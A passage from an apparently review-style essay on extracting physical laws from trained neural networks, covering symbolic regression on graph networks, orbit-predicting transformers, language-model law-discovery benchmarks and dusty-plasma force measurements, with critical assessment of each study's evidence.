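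Tan and colleagues first repeated the particle experiments, with four force laws in two dimensions. They added a method called pruning, which starts with 100 message entries and switches off the least variable ones during training. With pruning, PySR recovered the right form for all eight message entries (two per law), though one lacked a direction and a few had small stray constants. Pruning did as well as the bottleneck, and they say it doesn't require knowing the number of dimensions beforehand. Their description doesn't make clear what makes the pruning schedule stop at two entries.

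Some of the other results changed between the two studies. The noise penalty gave the right formula for the two-dimensional $1/r$ force but not for $1/r^2$ in 2020, and for $1/r^2$ but not for $1/r$ in 2026. The unconstrained network had no successes in 2020 but succeeded in four of eight entries in 2026. The studies count successes somewhat differently, but a researcher studying an unknown force would see only one of these outcomes and could not check it against the right formula. The second study does not quite bring the force laws to level 5 either, because it used the first study's simulation code and Cranmer is an author of both.

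The second set of experiments recovered solutions to known differential equations. Tan and colleagues trained physics-informed neural networks, which pay a penalty during training whenever their output violates a given equation. Each network saw only ten data points. For heat spreading along a rod, the exact solution is $e^{-\pi^2\alpha t}\sin(\pi x)$, where $\alpha$ sets how fast heat spreads. The distilled formula was

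$$u(x,t)=e^{-1.981t}\sin(3.144x)$$

This implies $\alpha=0.201$, close to the true value of 0.200. For a vibrating wave, the wave speed was also correct, at 0.670. For a damped spring, the damping was exact, but the frequency was about 1.4% too low and a small timing shift was missing.

In these examples, the researchers gave the network the law and recovered a solution, so they did not discover a law. They also included the damped spring's constants in the training goal. *A Data-Free Symbolic Regression Approach for Solving Equations* (2026) skips the physics-informed network and searches for an explicit solution to the equation. The network is more useful when some constants are unknown and there are only a few measurements from which to estimate them, as in the heat and wave examples.

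### Equations for a chaotic system

The third experiment is closer to discovery, because the network never saw the governing equations. The Lorenz system is a standard example of chaos, with three quantities that change according to

$$\dot z_x=\sigma(z_y-z_x),\quad \dot z_y=z_x(\rho-z_z)-z_y,\quad \dot z_z=z_xz_y-\beta z_z$$

Tan and colleagues hid it by mixing the three quantities at random into ten measured signals. Their network compresses the ten signals into three numbers, predicts how those numbers will change, and expands the prediction back to ten. They distilled the middle part, which makes the prediction, because the compression and expansion are both linear and so the middle part has to learn the dynamics.

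On a later stretch of the trajectory used for training, the network had a mean squared error of 8.2, compared with 15.7 for the formulas, or 12.7 after the researchers retrained the linear parts around them. All three errors are tiny next to the variation in the data (about 8,600). But on 200 new trajectories with random starting points, both versions with formulas did substantially better than the network. The dark matter formulas also lost a little accuracy near the training data and gained much more away from it.

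The distilled equations still differ from the Lorenz equations. Tan and colleagues say this is because the network learned its own coordinates and did not learn the dynamics exactly. The coordinates cannot explain every difference, because two of the three distilled equations contain products of three variables. The Lorenz equations contain products of at most two, and a linear change of coordinates preserves that limit. The products of three must therefore be errors made by either the network or the regression. SINDy, an older method that chooses terms from a fixed list, could have excluded them, but only if its users had known to leave such products off the list. Tan and colleagues compare the designs of the two methods but not their accuracy.

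### Too many formulas

A list from PySR usually contains several formulas that fit about equally well, and a different program may return a different list. *Decomposable Neural Symbolic Regression* (2025) reports that on one test problem, PySR returned a long chain of nested hyperbolic functions, while a rival method returned a ratio of polynomials. On another, the two methods returned formulas that look different but are nearly the same once one simplifies a sine. Someone therefore has to do the algebra to find out whether two formulas really disagree.

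The scoring rule can also pass over a correct formula. Tan and colleagues distilled the arithmetic of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, by treating its answers as the output of a function. For the product of two three-digit numbers, $x_0$ and $x_1$, the winning formula was

$$x_1\Big(x_0+\frac{1}{1.66-31.3\sin x_0}\Big)$$

The plain product was also on the list. Tan and colleagues interpret the extra term as a sign of systematic errors in the model. But it is hard to imagine why a language model would compute the sine of a three-digit number, and the term may only help the regression fit some wrong answers. The formula could match the model's outputs well without accurately describing how the model multiplies.

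Bartlett and colleagues report that participants at a 2025 Royal Society meeting considered measures such as mean squared error insufficient for judging a formula, since a good fit does not guarantee sensible behaviour outside the data. One alternative is minimum description length, which means choosing the formula that minimises the information needed to write it down plus the information needed to correct its errors. This gives a principled reason to stop making a formula longer. It does not show whether the formula describes a real mechanism, and Bartlett and colleagues stress that judging this still requires human knowledge of the subject.

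A formula distilled faithfully from a network also reproduces the network's mistakes. Cranmer and colleagues refit the constants to the original data, which corrects small numerical errors but doesn't change the form of the formula. In one of their failed cases, a spring force in three dimensions, the regression returned $0.57\,\Delta y+0.32\,\Delta z$. This formula omits the spring's natural length, at which the force should vanish, yet it looks like a reasonable law. They recognised the failure because they had written the simulation. With measurements from nature, researchers have to find such an error by using the formula to predict something the network has not already fitted.

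## Planetary orbits as a test of whether networks hold Newton's law

Planetary motion lets researchers test symbolic distillation on a real system whose law physicists already know. According to Newton's law of gravitation, two bodies with masses $m_1$ and $m_2$, a distance $r$ apart, attract each other with the force

$$F=G\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2}$$

where $G$ is a constant. Two groups have trained networks on orbits and looked for this law in what the networks learned. One recovered it, along with the masses of the planets and moons. The other trained a much larger network that predicted orbits almost perfectly, and got a different wrong law from each of five samples.

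### Newton's law from thirty years of orbits

In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) applied the graph-network method of Cranmer and colleagues to the solar system. They took the positions and velocities of 31 bodies (the Sun, the planets, and the moons heavier than $10^{18}$ kilograms) from NASA's Horizons database. The data cover January 1980 to January 2013 in half-hour steps. They used the first 30 years, about one orbit of Saturn, for training and the last three to check the predictions.

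Horizons is an ephemeris, a table of positions that NASA computes by fitting equations of motion that include gravity to observations from telescopes, radar and spacecraft. The network therefore learned from the output of a gravitational model rather than from raw observations, although the model matches the real planets' motion extremely closely.

The network computes

$$F_{ij}=\phi(w_i,w_j,x_j-x_i),\qquad F_{ji}=-F_{ij},\qquad \hat a_i=\frac{1}{w_i}\sum_{j\ne i}F_{ij}$$

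$x_i$ is the position of body $i$, $\hat a_i$ is its predicted acceleration, and $\phi$ is a small ordinary network that computes a force for each of the 465 pairs of bodies. Each body also has a single number, $w_i$, which is trainable for every body except the Sun, whose value the researchers fixed at 1. The middle equation is Newton's third law, that the forces two bodies exert on each other are equal and opposite. The last is his second law, that acceleration is force divided by mass.

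Lemos and colleagues also built in two symmetries. The network receives only the differences between positions, so its predictions stay the same if the whole solar system moves. They rotated the system at random in every training step to teach the network that no direction in space is special.

The network wasn't given the masses, but the built-in laws of motion force $w_i$ to act as a mass. If two bodies pull only on each other, with accelerations of size $a_1$ and $a_2$, the laws require $w_1a_1=w_2a_2$, so $w_1/w_2=a_2/a_1$. A body that accelerates half as much as its partner must therefore have twice the $w$. Unlike in Cranmer and colleagues' simulations, the mass of the body that feels the force can't drop out of the formula, because the same force must account for the motion of both bodies.

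By the same argument, the method should fail when a body is too light or too isolated to move anything else noticeably, because there is no second acceleration to compare with its own. Lemos and colleagues did find that the network estimated masses worst for bodies with little gravitational influence on the others, such as Mercury and Venus, which have no moons, and small moons such as Phoebe.

The trained network's predicted accelerations had an average squared relative error of about 0.2%, which corresponds to a typical error of 4% to 5%. Its orbits drifted away from the true ones after several months. The researchers then recorded 500 examples of the inputs and outputs of $\phi$ and ran PySR on them. Out of more than 100 million formulas, the one with the best balance of accuracy and brevity was

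$$\vec F=-\frac{G\,M_1M_2}{r^3}\,\vec r$$

This is Newton's law in vector form. Since $\vec r$ has length $r$, the force still falls off as $1/r^2$. The formula also predicted the orbits in the last three years better than both the other candidates and the network it came from.

At first, the learned masses had an average error of about 9.1%. Lemos and colleagues then replaced $\phi$ with the formula and refitted the masses, which reduced the error to about 1.6%. With these masses, the formula predicted the orbits as well as Newton's law does with the true masses.

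The percentages may make the method look more accurate than it is. The network stores the logarithms of the masses, and the published plots compare logarithms, but the paper doesn't specify whether the percentages are errors in the masses or in their logarithms. For the lightest moons, whose mass is about $10^{-12}$ of the Sun's, an error of 1.6% in the logarithm would mean a mass wrong by a factor of about 1.5, and an error of 9.1% would mean a factor of more than 10. Errors of this size would fit better with the finding that some of the masses are nearly impossible to estimate.

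The recovered law is at level 2 because it works on the last three years of data, although the researchers also used those years to decide when to stop training. *Decomposing heterogeneous dynamical systems with graph neural networks* (2024) followed Lemos and colleagues' procedure on 960 simulated particles and recovered both the $1/r^2$ law and the hidden masses, which gives the approach some outside support. The networks in that study could not predict individual paths precisely over long periods, so a network can yield the right formula even if it is a mediocre simulator.

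### A transformer that predicts orbits

Lemos and colleagues built much of Newtonian mechanics into their network. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* whether a general-purpose transformer would learn any of it from orbits alone. They treated the transformer as a small example of a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks.

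The training data came from 10 million simulated solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets, whose positions were recorded at intervals of either a week or six months. The simulations left out the planets' pull on each other. Each coordinate was divided into 7,000 bins, so that a position became a pair of tokens. The transformer, with 109 million parameters, learned to predict the next token.

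It did this very well on systems it had not seen, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than if it had guessed that the planet stays where it is, and 100 steps ahead it was still about 1,000 times smaller.

### The inductive bias probe

A linear probe cannot show whether a transformer relies on the information it stores, so Vafa and colleagues studied how the transformer learns something new. To learn from a few examples, a model has to make assumptions about the remaining cases, and these assumptions are its inductive bias. If the transformer has learned Newtonian mechanics, it should generalise from the quantities that matter in that theory. The inductive bias probe tests this in six steps.

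1. The researchers choose a world model, which assigns a state to every input. For a planet and its star, the Newtonian state consists of six numbers: two masses, and two coordinates each for relative position and relative velocity.
2. They invent many small tasks in which the answer depends only on the state. Vafa and colleagues made 100 tasks of 100 examples each, and the answer in each task was a different weighted sum of the six numbers.
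3. They fine-tune a separate copy of the transformer on each task, which means continuing its training on those examples.
4. They give all the copies the same new inputs and record their answers.
5. For each pair of inputs, they measure how similar the answers are across all the copies.
6. They do the same with an "oracle", a simple model that receives the state directly, and compare the two sets of similarities.

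In the orbit experiment, the similarity between inputs $x_i$ and $x_j$ is

$$\hat I(x_i,x_j)=-\,\mathbb E_D\big[(\hat m_D(x_i)-\hat m_D(x_j))^2\big]$$

where $\hat m_D$ is the copy fine-tuned on task $D$ and $\mathbb E_D$ is the average over tasks. A value near zero means that the copies almost always give the two inputs similar answers. If the transformer generalised from the Newtonian state, its similarities would match the oracle's, and a plot of one against the other would follow a 45-degree line.

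The result was far from that line. The fine-tuned copies often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states, and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

However, the comparison favored the oracle, which was given the planet's mass. The transformer could hardly have inferred the mass, because a light planet and a heavy one follow practically the same path around a star. The same problem spoiled some of Lemos and colleagues' mass estimates.

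Vafa and colleagues' additional experiment largely deals with this objection. They trained another transformer on 10 million systems of two bodies with comparable masses, where both bodies move noticeably and their paths reveal the masses. They also made the task easier by giving the transformer two labelled points from each test trajectory, but the results were still poor.

### Five wrong laws

Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the transformer to predict the force on the planets of our own solar system, giving it the true force vector at 1% of the points. They rescaled the forces so that the largest on each planet was 1, which removed the masses from the problem. The transformer only had to learn that the force points toward the Sun and weakens with the square of the distance, but its predictions were poor. A simple model that received the true state did well with the same 1% of labels.

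To search for a formula, they fine-tuned the transformer on the size of the force in about 9,000 systems and had it predict the force in others. They then drew five samples of 1,000 predictions each, which they call galaxies, and ran PySR on each sample.

| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant |
|---|---|
| True law | $m_1m_2/r^2$ |
| Galaxy 1 | $\left(\sin\frac{1}{\sin(r-0.24)}+1.45\right)\cdot\frac{1}{1/r+m_2}$ |
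| Galaxy 2 | $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ |
| Galaxy 3 | $\cos(\sin(0.48/m_1))$ |
| Galaxy 4 | $\sin(r+8569.2+1/m_1)$ |
| Galaxy 5 | $\cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$ |

The same procedure returned Newton's law all five times when it used predictions from the simple model that received the state. The regression could therefore find the law when the predictions were good enough.

The evidence does not establish Vafa and colleagues' conclusion that the transformer behaves as if it applied a different law to each sample. All five samples came from one fine-tuned model, and symbolic regression always returns some formula, even for numbers that follow no simple rule. If the predictions were merely inaccurate, PySR could easily return a different formula for each sample by fitting that sample's errors.

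The formula for galaxy 2 contains only $m_1$, and the one for galaxy 5 contains only $m_2$. One of these masses is the planet's, which is at most a thousandth of the Sun's. Varying the planet's mass barely changes a cosine or an exponential, so one of the two "laws" gives practically the same force everywhere. The regression seems to have found almost nothing to fit. To show that the transformer switches between laws, the researchers would need to compare it with a model that uses one rule throughout and makes errors of similar size.

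The failure to predict force is well supported, at level 2, but the five formulas do not reach level 1 as descriptions of what the transformer computes.

Vafa and colleagues' account of what a model learns instead is more convincing for Othello, a board game in which players place discs on an 8 × 8 board. They trained models on lists of moves and then fine-tuned one to reconstruct the board. Its reconstructions were often wrong, but they frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the true board. The model had apparently kept enough information to predict a legal next move, which was all its original training required.

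The Othello results also give a reason not to rely on the probe alone. On the probe's two scores for games, the trained transformer was no better than an untrained one at treating identical boards alike (0.70 against 0.71), and worse at telling different boards apart (0.62 against 0.84). Yet when both learned a new task, deciding which colour has more discs on the board, the trained transformer reached 95.6% accuracy and the untrained one 75.4%. Training had therefore given the transformer something useful about the board that the probe did not detect.

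In a small test, Vafa and colleagues gave three language models (OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the positions of a planet and ten values of the force, without saying that the values were forces. The models mostly failed to predict the remaining values. Their training text certainly included Newton's law, so a model can be trained on text that states a law and still not apply it to unlabelled numbers.

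### Kepler's ellipses or Newton's forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) replied in *From Kepler to Newton*. They traced the missing force to three choices Vafa and colleagues made in training the transformer, and changed them one at a time.

Each bin is represented by a list of numbers, called an embedding, that starts out random, so before training the transformer has no information that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. Liu and colleagues first fitted a linear probe to the released transformer's embeddings and recovered the coordinates with an $R^2$ of only about 0.86. In the recovered coordinates, a circular orbit appeared as four blurred clouds. They argue that a network without an accurate map of space cannot compute the distances it needs to calculate gravity.

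In smaller experiments with a point that moves back and forth along a line, they found that the quality of the map followed

$$1-R^2\approx 0.52\,D^{-1.15}\,V^{1.33}$$

where $D$ is the number of training tokens and $V$ is the number of bins. Doubling the number of bins therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good. Using fewer bins helped much more than enlarging the embeddings, but bins that are too wide make the predictions coarse.

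The poor map is a plausible cause but probably not the whole explanation. The transformer predicted positions with an $R^2$ above 0.9999, so it must have had accurate information about them in some form. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the transformer could have stored the map in a way that a linear probe can't read.

Their preferred remedy was to drop the bins and give the transformer the coordinates themselves. This created a new problem. When a network predicts a long orbit, it uses each prediction as an input for the next, and small errors build up. The simulated planets fell into the sun or flew away. Liu and colleagues fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, while still asking for the correct next position:

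$$L=\sum_i\big\|r_{i+1}-f(r_i+\sigma\epsilon_i,\dots,r_0+\sigma\epsilon_0)\big\|^2$$

Here $f$ is the transformer, $r_i$ is the planet's position at step $i$, $\epsilon_i$ is random noise, and $\sigma$ sets its strength. The network learns to recover from slightly wrong inputs, such as its own earlier predictions. With the best noise level, coordinates gave better predictions than bins at every amount of training data. Without noise, coordinates could do worse than bins when there was a lot of data, which may be why Vafa and colleagues found that bins worked better.

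These two changes improved the predictions but did not produce a Newtonian model. Liu and colleagues had to shorten the context, the number of past positions the transformer can use, to get one. They fitted linear probes for the force and for the measurements of the orbit's ellipse, such as its length and width, and reported the best result from any layer.

| Past positions available | $R^2$ for the force | $R^2$ for the ellipse |
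|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

With a context of 100 positions, the transformer appears to fit an ellipse to the past positions and continue along the curve. This resembles the approach of Johannes Kepler, who described orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them. Shortening the context to two positions appears to make the transformer compute a force instead.

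The reason for two positions is in Newton's equations. For a short time step $\Delta t$,

$$r_{i+1}\approx 2r_i-r_{i-1}+a_i\,(\Delta t)^2$$

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line at constant speed, and the acceleration $a_i$ bends that path. A network that is given only $r_i$ and $r_{i-1}$ and still predicts well has to compute something close to the acceleration. In these simulations, the sun always has the same position and mass, so the acceleration depends only on the planet's position.

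The Newtonian result therefore follows almost directly from the design. In its conference version, *From Kepler to Newton* describes the added assumptions as simple and general, with little knowledge of the law built into them. That is fair for the noise and the coordinates, but Liu and colleagues chose a context of two positions because they knew Newton's law needs exactly two.

Someone without that knowledge would probably have chosen the longer context, because it predicted orbits more accurately. An ellipse fitted to 100 positions is less sensitive to noise than an acceleration estimated from two. Liu and colleagues speculate that the Newtonian model would do better in unfamiliar situations, but the Keplerian model had lower prediction errors in their comparison.

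The Keplerian model is also accurate for these data. With one planet and one sun, every closed orbit is an ellipse, and Kepler's and Newton's descriptions give the same path. This was also true of Vafa and colleagues' main dataset, because they left out the pull between planets. They generated the paths by solving Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's position along its ellipse. Lemos and colleagues' data differed because they included moons that orbit planets and planets that disturb each other.

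The paper compares Keplerian models to memorisation, but Liu, its lead author, argues in a blog post, *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, that several world models can fit the same observations equally well and that a Keplerian one is perfectly valid. He suggests training on more varied motion, including chaotic systems, where fitting a simple curve stops working. The blog post's view of Keplerian models seems better than the paper's, because an ellipse is compact knowledge that applies to planets the network has never seen. Someone who extracted it from a network in 1600 would have made a great discovery.

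Liu and colleagues' findings reach level 2 at most, because they come from probes without interventions. The researchers also did not repeat Vafa and colleagues' test of adapting the transformer to new tasks. A transformer with a context of two might pass that test, but the fact that probes can read the force from it does not guarantee that it would.

### What rediscovering Newton's law validates

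Lemos and colleagues present their result as validation that the method can discover unknown laws. It is good evidence that the network can learn a force and the masses at once from realistic data, and that symbolic regression can then turn the force into the right formula. Before this, the method had only worked on simulated particles. But success on a known law depends on choices that are easier to make when one knows the answer.

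Some of these choices build in a lot of physics. Newton published his laws of motion and his law of gravitation in the same book, and the network started with most of the laws of motion in order to find the law of gravitation. Vafa and colleagues make this comparison and describe such built-in assumptions as a promising way to improve transformers. Lemos and colleagues also acknowledge that the rediscovery was only possible because of these assumptions, and write that no method can discover a theory without making some.

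Lemos and colleagues also limited PySR to addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and gave it the distance $r$ as an input alongside the three coordinates. Calculating $r$ from the coordinates takes a square root, which PySR was not allowed to use, so without that input it could not have produced Newton's law exactly. Vafa and colleagues included sines, cosines and exponentials among the allowed operations, which made strange formulas much easier to produce. Distance is an obvious input for gravity, but with an unfamiliar force nobody knows in advance which combination of inputs will matter.

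Hindsight had less influence on the choice of formula. PySR's scoring rule picked Newton's law without help, and the law also gave the best orbits. In a real search, though, the researchers would have to decide whether to stop there. Newton's law is slightly wrong. Mercury's orbit turns slightly faster than it predicts, and physicists needed general relativity to explain the difference. A network whose accelerations are typically off by several percent could not reveal such a small effect, so this method would have returned Newton's law anyway.

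A more serious gap is that successful rediscoveries don't show how often the method returns a false law, because they only test it on systems that follow a short law that fits the network's assumptions. Suppose researchers apply the method to 100 unfamiliar systems, 20 of which follow such a law, and it finds all 20. If it also returns a believable but false formula for a quarter of the other 80, half of its believable laws are false.

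Vafa and colleagues' experiments show that false laws are easy to get. Nobody would believe a force that depends on the cosine of a cosine. But for the systems with two comparable masses, PySR returned

$$F\propto m_1e^{-r}$$

This short formula describes an attraction that grows with mass and fades quickly with distance, as some short-range forces do. A physicist who did not know Newton's law might well have taken it seriously. It would have failed a simple check, because it depends on only one of the two masses and so treats two similar bodies differently, but there may be no such obvious check for an unfamiliar system.

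### Worlds with different laws

Researchers can test how often a method produces false laws by inventing worlds whose true laws they know but keep hidden from the method and, ideally, from the people running it. The graph-network studies began with invented worlds. Besides gravity, *Learning Symbolic Physics with Graph Networks* used a string of ten particles joined by forces that grow with the square of the distance. But the people who chose these laws also designed the networks, and each law fitted the design.

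Work on language models has made much more use of invented laws, because a language model that proposes Newton's law may simply remember it. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of recall in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*. They asked 14 models for the best published formula for each of 118 problems from current research, giving them the names and descriptions of the variables but no data. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best recall, reproducing 44.1% of the formulas.

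For each problem, Huang and colleagues also built a "parallel world", a simulator that follows an altered version of a published formula, for example with an extra term. Models could choose which measurements to make. A model would score 50% for recovering the published formula without the alteration, and 100% for recovering the whole altered formula. GPT-6 averaged 72.5%, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 58.7%, and most other models scored near or below 50%.

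The same models also tried to improve on published formulas using real data. Huang and colleagues checked separately whether each proposal fitted held-out data and whether it made scientific sense. When two models' formulas for a problem differed in fit, the better-fitting one was also more scientifically valid in only 53.6% of cases, counting ties as half, compared with the 50% expected from choosing at random. In one nuclear physics problem, a model's best-fitting formula contained a resonance (a peak in the response at a particular energy) that does not exist.

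*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) altered the physics more deeply. Its 22 simulated worlds include hidden particles, extra dimensions, and forces that change over time. A language model places test particles, observes how they move, and then submits a program that predicts the motion and an explanation of the law. To pass, the program must be accurate on new particles and the explanation must match a description written by an expert. The strongest of 11 models passed in only about half of the worlds, and the model with the most accurate predictions did not have the best explanations.

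These worlds would also be difficult for the methods in this section. Wiemann and colleagues' simulator gives each particle one number for how strongly it pulls on others and another for how strongly it responds. When the two differ, forces are no longer equal and opposite, and Lemos and colleagues' network could not represent them correctly. The network would still train, and PySR would still return a formula. If some particles were hidden, the network might attribute their pull to the visible ones.

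Invented worlds also have limits. *SciGame* (2026), which pairs real scientific relations with altered versions, lists several: its simulators have no measurement noise, its alterations come from a limited set, and most of its 44 families of tasks are from physics. According to Wiemann and colleagues, language models' performance on an earlier benchmark, NewtonBench, halved when its designers added a minimal amount of noise.

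None of these benchmarks involves examining the inside of a trained network, but their simulators would suit a blind test of symbolic distillation. One group would choose the simulated worlds, including some with no short law and some that break the network's assumptions. Another group would train the networks, distil them, and commit to a formula, or to no formula, before seeing the answers. Counting the false laws they submitted would give an error rate, which the rediscovery of Newton's law cannot provide.

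## New physical relations from dusty plasma and ocean waves

Recovering Newton's law shows that a method can work, but not that it will find anything new. Two studies have applied related methods to problems with unknown answers, using real measurements. One studied the forces between dust particles in a plasma, and the other studied the conditions in which unusually large ocean waves form. In both systems, many simple parts interact in ways that are hard to derive from basic laws. Bartlett and colleagues consider such systems especially promising for finding new equations from data.

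### Dust particles that float in a plasma

A plasma is a gas in which some atoms have split into electrons and positively charged ions. Dusty plasma, which occurs in Saturn's rings and between the stars, also contains small solid particles. The particles pick up electrons, become negatively charged and repel each other. The surrounding plasma weakens this repulsion at a distance, an effect called screening.

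Yu, Abdelaleem and colleagues studied these forces in the laboratory for *Physics-tailored machine learning reveals unexpected physics in dusty plasmas* (2023, published in PNAS in 2025). They put plastic spheres, 8 to 12.8 micrometres across, into thin argon gas above a metal plate. The spheres floated about 4 mm above the plate, where an upward electric force balanced their weight, and a magnet made them circulate. A sheet of laser light swept through them 200 times a second while a camera recorded each sphere's path in three dimensions.

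Ions stream down past the spheres at more than 2 km per second and gather beneath each one in a positively charged wake. A sphere's wake attracts other spheres that float lower down, so two spheres at different heights can exert unequal forces on each other. (The flowing plasma makes up the difference.)

### A separate network for each kind of force

Yu and colleagues assumed that the horizontal acceleration of sphere $i$ is

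$$\ddot{\vec\rho}_i=\sum_{j\ne i}f_{ij}\,\hat\rho_{ij}+\vec f_i^{\,\text{env}}-\gamma_i\,\dot{\vec\rho}_i$$

where $\vec\rho_i$ is its horizontal position and each dot is a rate of change. The sum adds up the pushes $f_{ij}$ from the other spheres, each along the line $\hat\rho_{ij}$ between the pair. The term $\vec f_i^{\,\text{env}}$ covers outside forces, such as the electric field that keeps the spheres together, and $\gamma_i$ is the drag from the gas. All the forces are divided by the sphere's mass.

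Each term has its own small network. The network for $f_{ij}$ receives the horizontal distance between two spheres, their heights, and a number representing each sphere's size. The network for outside forces receives one sphere's position and size number, and the network for drag receives only the size number. The researchers did not know each sphere's size, so they used its average height as the size number, since heavier spheres float lower. Because the network for outside forces never receives the positions of the other spheres, it cannot easily model the interactions between spheres that $f_{ij}$ describes.

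The researchers trained all three networks together to match the measured accelerations. Calculating an acceleration directly from noisy positions makes the noise much worse, so they multiplied both sides of the equation by a smooth function $w$ and integrated over a window of 0.08 seconds. Since $w$ and its slope are zero at both ends of the window,

$$\int \ddot x\,w\,dt=\int x\,\ddot w\,dt$$

and the derivatives fall on $w$, which is known exactly, instead of on the data.

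Yu and colleagues ran five experiments, with between 9 and 18 spheres, and trained new networks for each. They divided every recording into ten stretches of time and tested on each stretch after training on the other nine. The average $R^2$ was between 0.991 and 0.996, so the errors were typically 6% to 9% of the size of the accelerations. As they point out, this only shows that the sum of the forces is right. An error in one term could cancel an error in another.

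### Unequal forces

With the trained networks, the researchers could calculate the force between any two spheres at a chosen distance and height. For two nearly identical spheres, one 0.15 mm higher than the other, the force on the upper sphere was about twice the force on the lower one at the shortest distance. When the height difference was 0.3 mm, the upper sphere attracted the lower one.

At equal heights, the two forces were the same. This means little for nearly identical spheres, because the network receives almost the same inputs in both directions. A better test is a pair of different sizes, whose accelerations at equal heights differed by a constant factor of 2.6 across the range of distances. Nothing in the network required this constant ratio, which is expected if the forces are equal and one sphere is 2.6 times heavier.

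Theorists had already predicted both the unequal forces and the attraction, so these results confirm existing theory. *AI Reveals Unexpected New Physics in Dusty Plasma* (2025), an announcement from the researchers' university, Emory, presents the study as a discovery of new physical laws. The study's findings on the range of the force and the charge on the spheres depart from standard theory.

### The range of the force and the charge

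To measure these, the researchers took the network's forces for pairs at equal heights and fitted a textbook formula to them:

$$m_if_{ij}=\frac{q_iq_j}{4\pi\epsilon_0\,\rho}\left(\frac1\rho+\frac1\lambda\right)e^{-\rho/\lambda}$$

Here $m_i$ is the mass of sphere $i$, $q_i$ and $q_j$ are the charges, $\rho$ is the distance and $\epsilon_0$ is a physical constant. The screening length $\lambda$ sets how far the force reaches.

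Physicists usually assume that the screening length $\lambda$ depends only on the plasma. In the fits, it was almost three times as long for a pair of large spheres as for a pair of small ones. Yu and colleagues warn that the formula is only an approximation, since the fits show systematic errors, and that the fitted $\lambda$ partly reflects the wakes. When they added wakes to a simulation with a fixed $\lambda$, the method returned a value 35% shorter. They also cite a 2010 experiment that studied the vibrations of dust particles and found that $\lambda$ increases with particle size. The effect was not entirely new, but the earlier experiment supports it with a different method.

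For the charge, the standard theory treats each sphere as a small capacitor, so the charge should be proportional to the diameter. Mass is proportional to the cube of the diameter, which gives

$$q\propto m^{p},\qquad p=\tfrac13$$

The fitted values of $p$ ranged from 0.30 to 0.80 and increased with gas pressure. A 12.8-micrometre sphere has about 4.1 times the mass of an 8-micrometre one, so it would carry 1.6 times the charge if $p=1/3$ and 3.1 times if $p=0.8$.

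The study does not explain this. The standard theory ignores collisions between ions and gas atoms, which become more common as the pressure rises. But according to Yu and colleagues, collisions should reduce the charge on large spheres and push $p$ below 1/3, which is the wrong direction. The link with pressure is less certain than the deviation, because the five experiments covered only three pressures and differed in other ways, such as the number of spheres.

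### Weighing the spheres in two ways

The researchers checked their networks by estimating each sphere's mass in two ways. One estimate uses the forces between spheres. Two spheres at the same height exert equal and opposite forces on each other, so the resulting accelerations give the ratio of their masses, as in Lemos and colleagues' study of planets and moons. Dividing every mass by four and every charge by two would leave the fit unchanged, so the researchers set the scale by fixing the average mass of the largest spheres at the manufacturer's value, 1.65 billionths of a gram.

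The other estimate comes from drag. According to Epstein's law, a sphere of diameter $d$ (in micrometres) in argon at pressure $P$ (in pascals) has

$$\gamma=\frac{12.2\,P}{d}$$

per second. The network's value for $\gamma$ therefore gives the diameter, and the density of the plastic then gives the mass. The two estimates agreed closely in all five experiments, and also matched the known sizes of the spheres.

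This is a good check because the estimates come from different networks and rely on different physics. They are not fully independent, since the researchers trained the networks together on the same paths and gave them the same numbers for particle size. Yu and colleagues also take the agreement as a sign that the charges are right, which is less convincing. The charges cancel out of the mass ratio, which depends only on the ratio of two accelerations, so the masses could be right even if the charges were wrong.

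A simulation gives better support for the charges. It included 15 spheres with wakes and charges that followed the standard theory, and the method recovered those charges accurately. So the method does not seem to produce false deviations from the theory on its own, at least when the simulation includes the relevant physics.

A remaining weakness is that the charge changes steeply with height, so the researchers had to compare all the spheres at one height, where many of them spent little time. In the 15-sphere experiment, the smallest spheres floated on average 0.2 mm above this height and the largest nearly 0.2 mm below it, while a sphere typically moved about 0.12 mm vertically. The network therefore had few examples of large and small spheres together at that height. In the highest-pressure experiment, which also had the largest $p$, the spheres moved even less, by about 0.03 mm. The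 error bars might not reveal a problem, because they show how much the results of ten trained models differ and leave out any error that all ten share.

### How much the dust networks contributed

This model is readable mostly because of its design. Yu and colleagues built in the assumptions that the forces act in pairs, along the line between two spheres, and that drag is proportional to speed. They did not search for concepts in the activations or run symbolic regression, and the formula for the force was already in textbooks. The networks learned the strength of each force at every distance and height, which would be very hard to measure one pair at a time in a moving group. The new claims come from comparing these measurements with theory. Yu and colleagues say they know of no other method of inferring forces that treats particles as individuals, although Lemos and colleagues' network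 also learned a separate mass for each planet and moon.

The networks' predictions are at level 2, because they hold on stretches of the recordings left out of training. The unusual charges are also at level 2, because the researchers inferred them from experimental data and did not test them in a new experiment. The link between range and size partly reaches level 3, because the 2010 experiment found the same trend with another method. In 2026, the paper won PNAS's Cozzarelli Prize for mathematical and physical sciences, according to Emory University's *Emory scientists receive Cozzarelli Prize for discovery of new physics* (2026). The prize shows that other scientists value the work, but it is not a replication. To reach level 4, someone could measure the charges with another method at several pressures while keeping everything else the same.

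### Rogue waves in the records of 158 buoys

A rogue wave is one whose height from crest to trough is more than twice the significant wave height, $H_s$. Significant wave height is four times the standard deviation of the sea surface height, so it measures how rough the sea is at the time. Any sea can produce a rogue wave by chance, but some conditions make one more likely, and researchers disagree about which physical processes matter.

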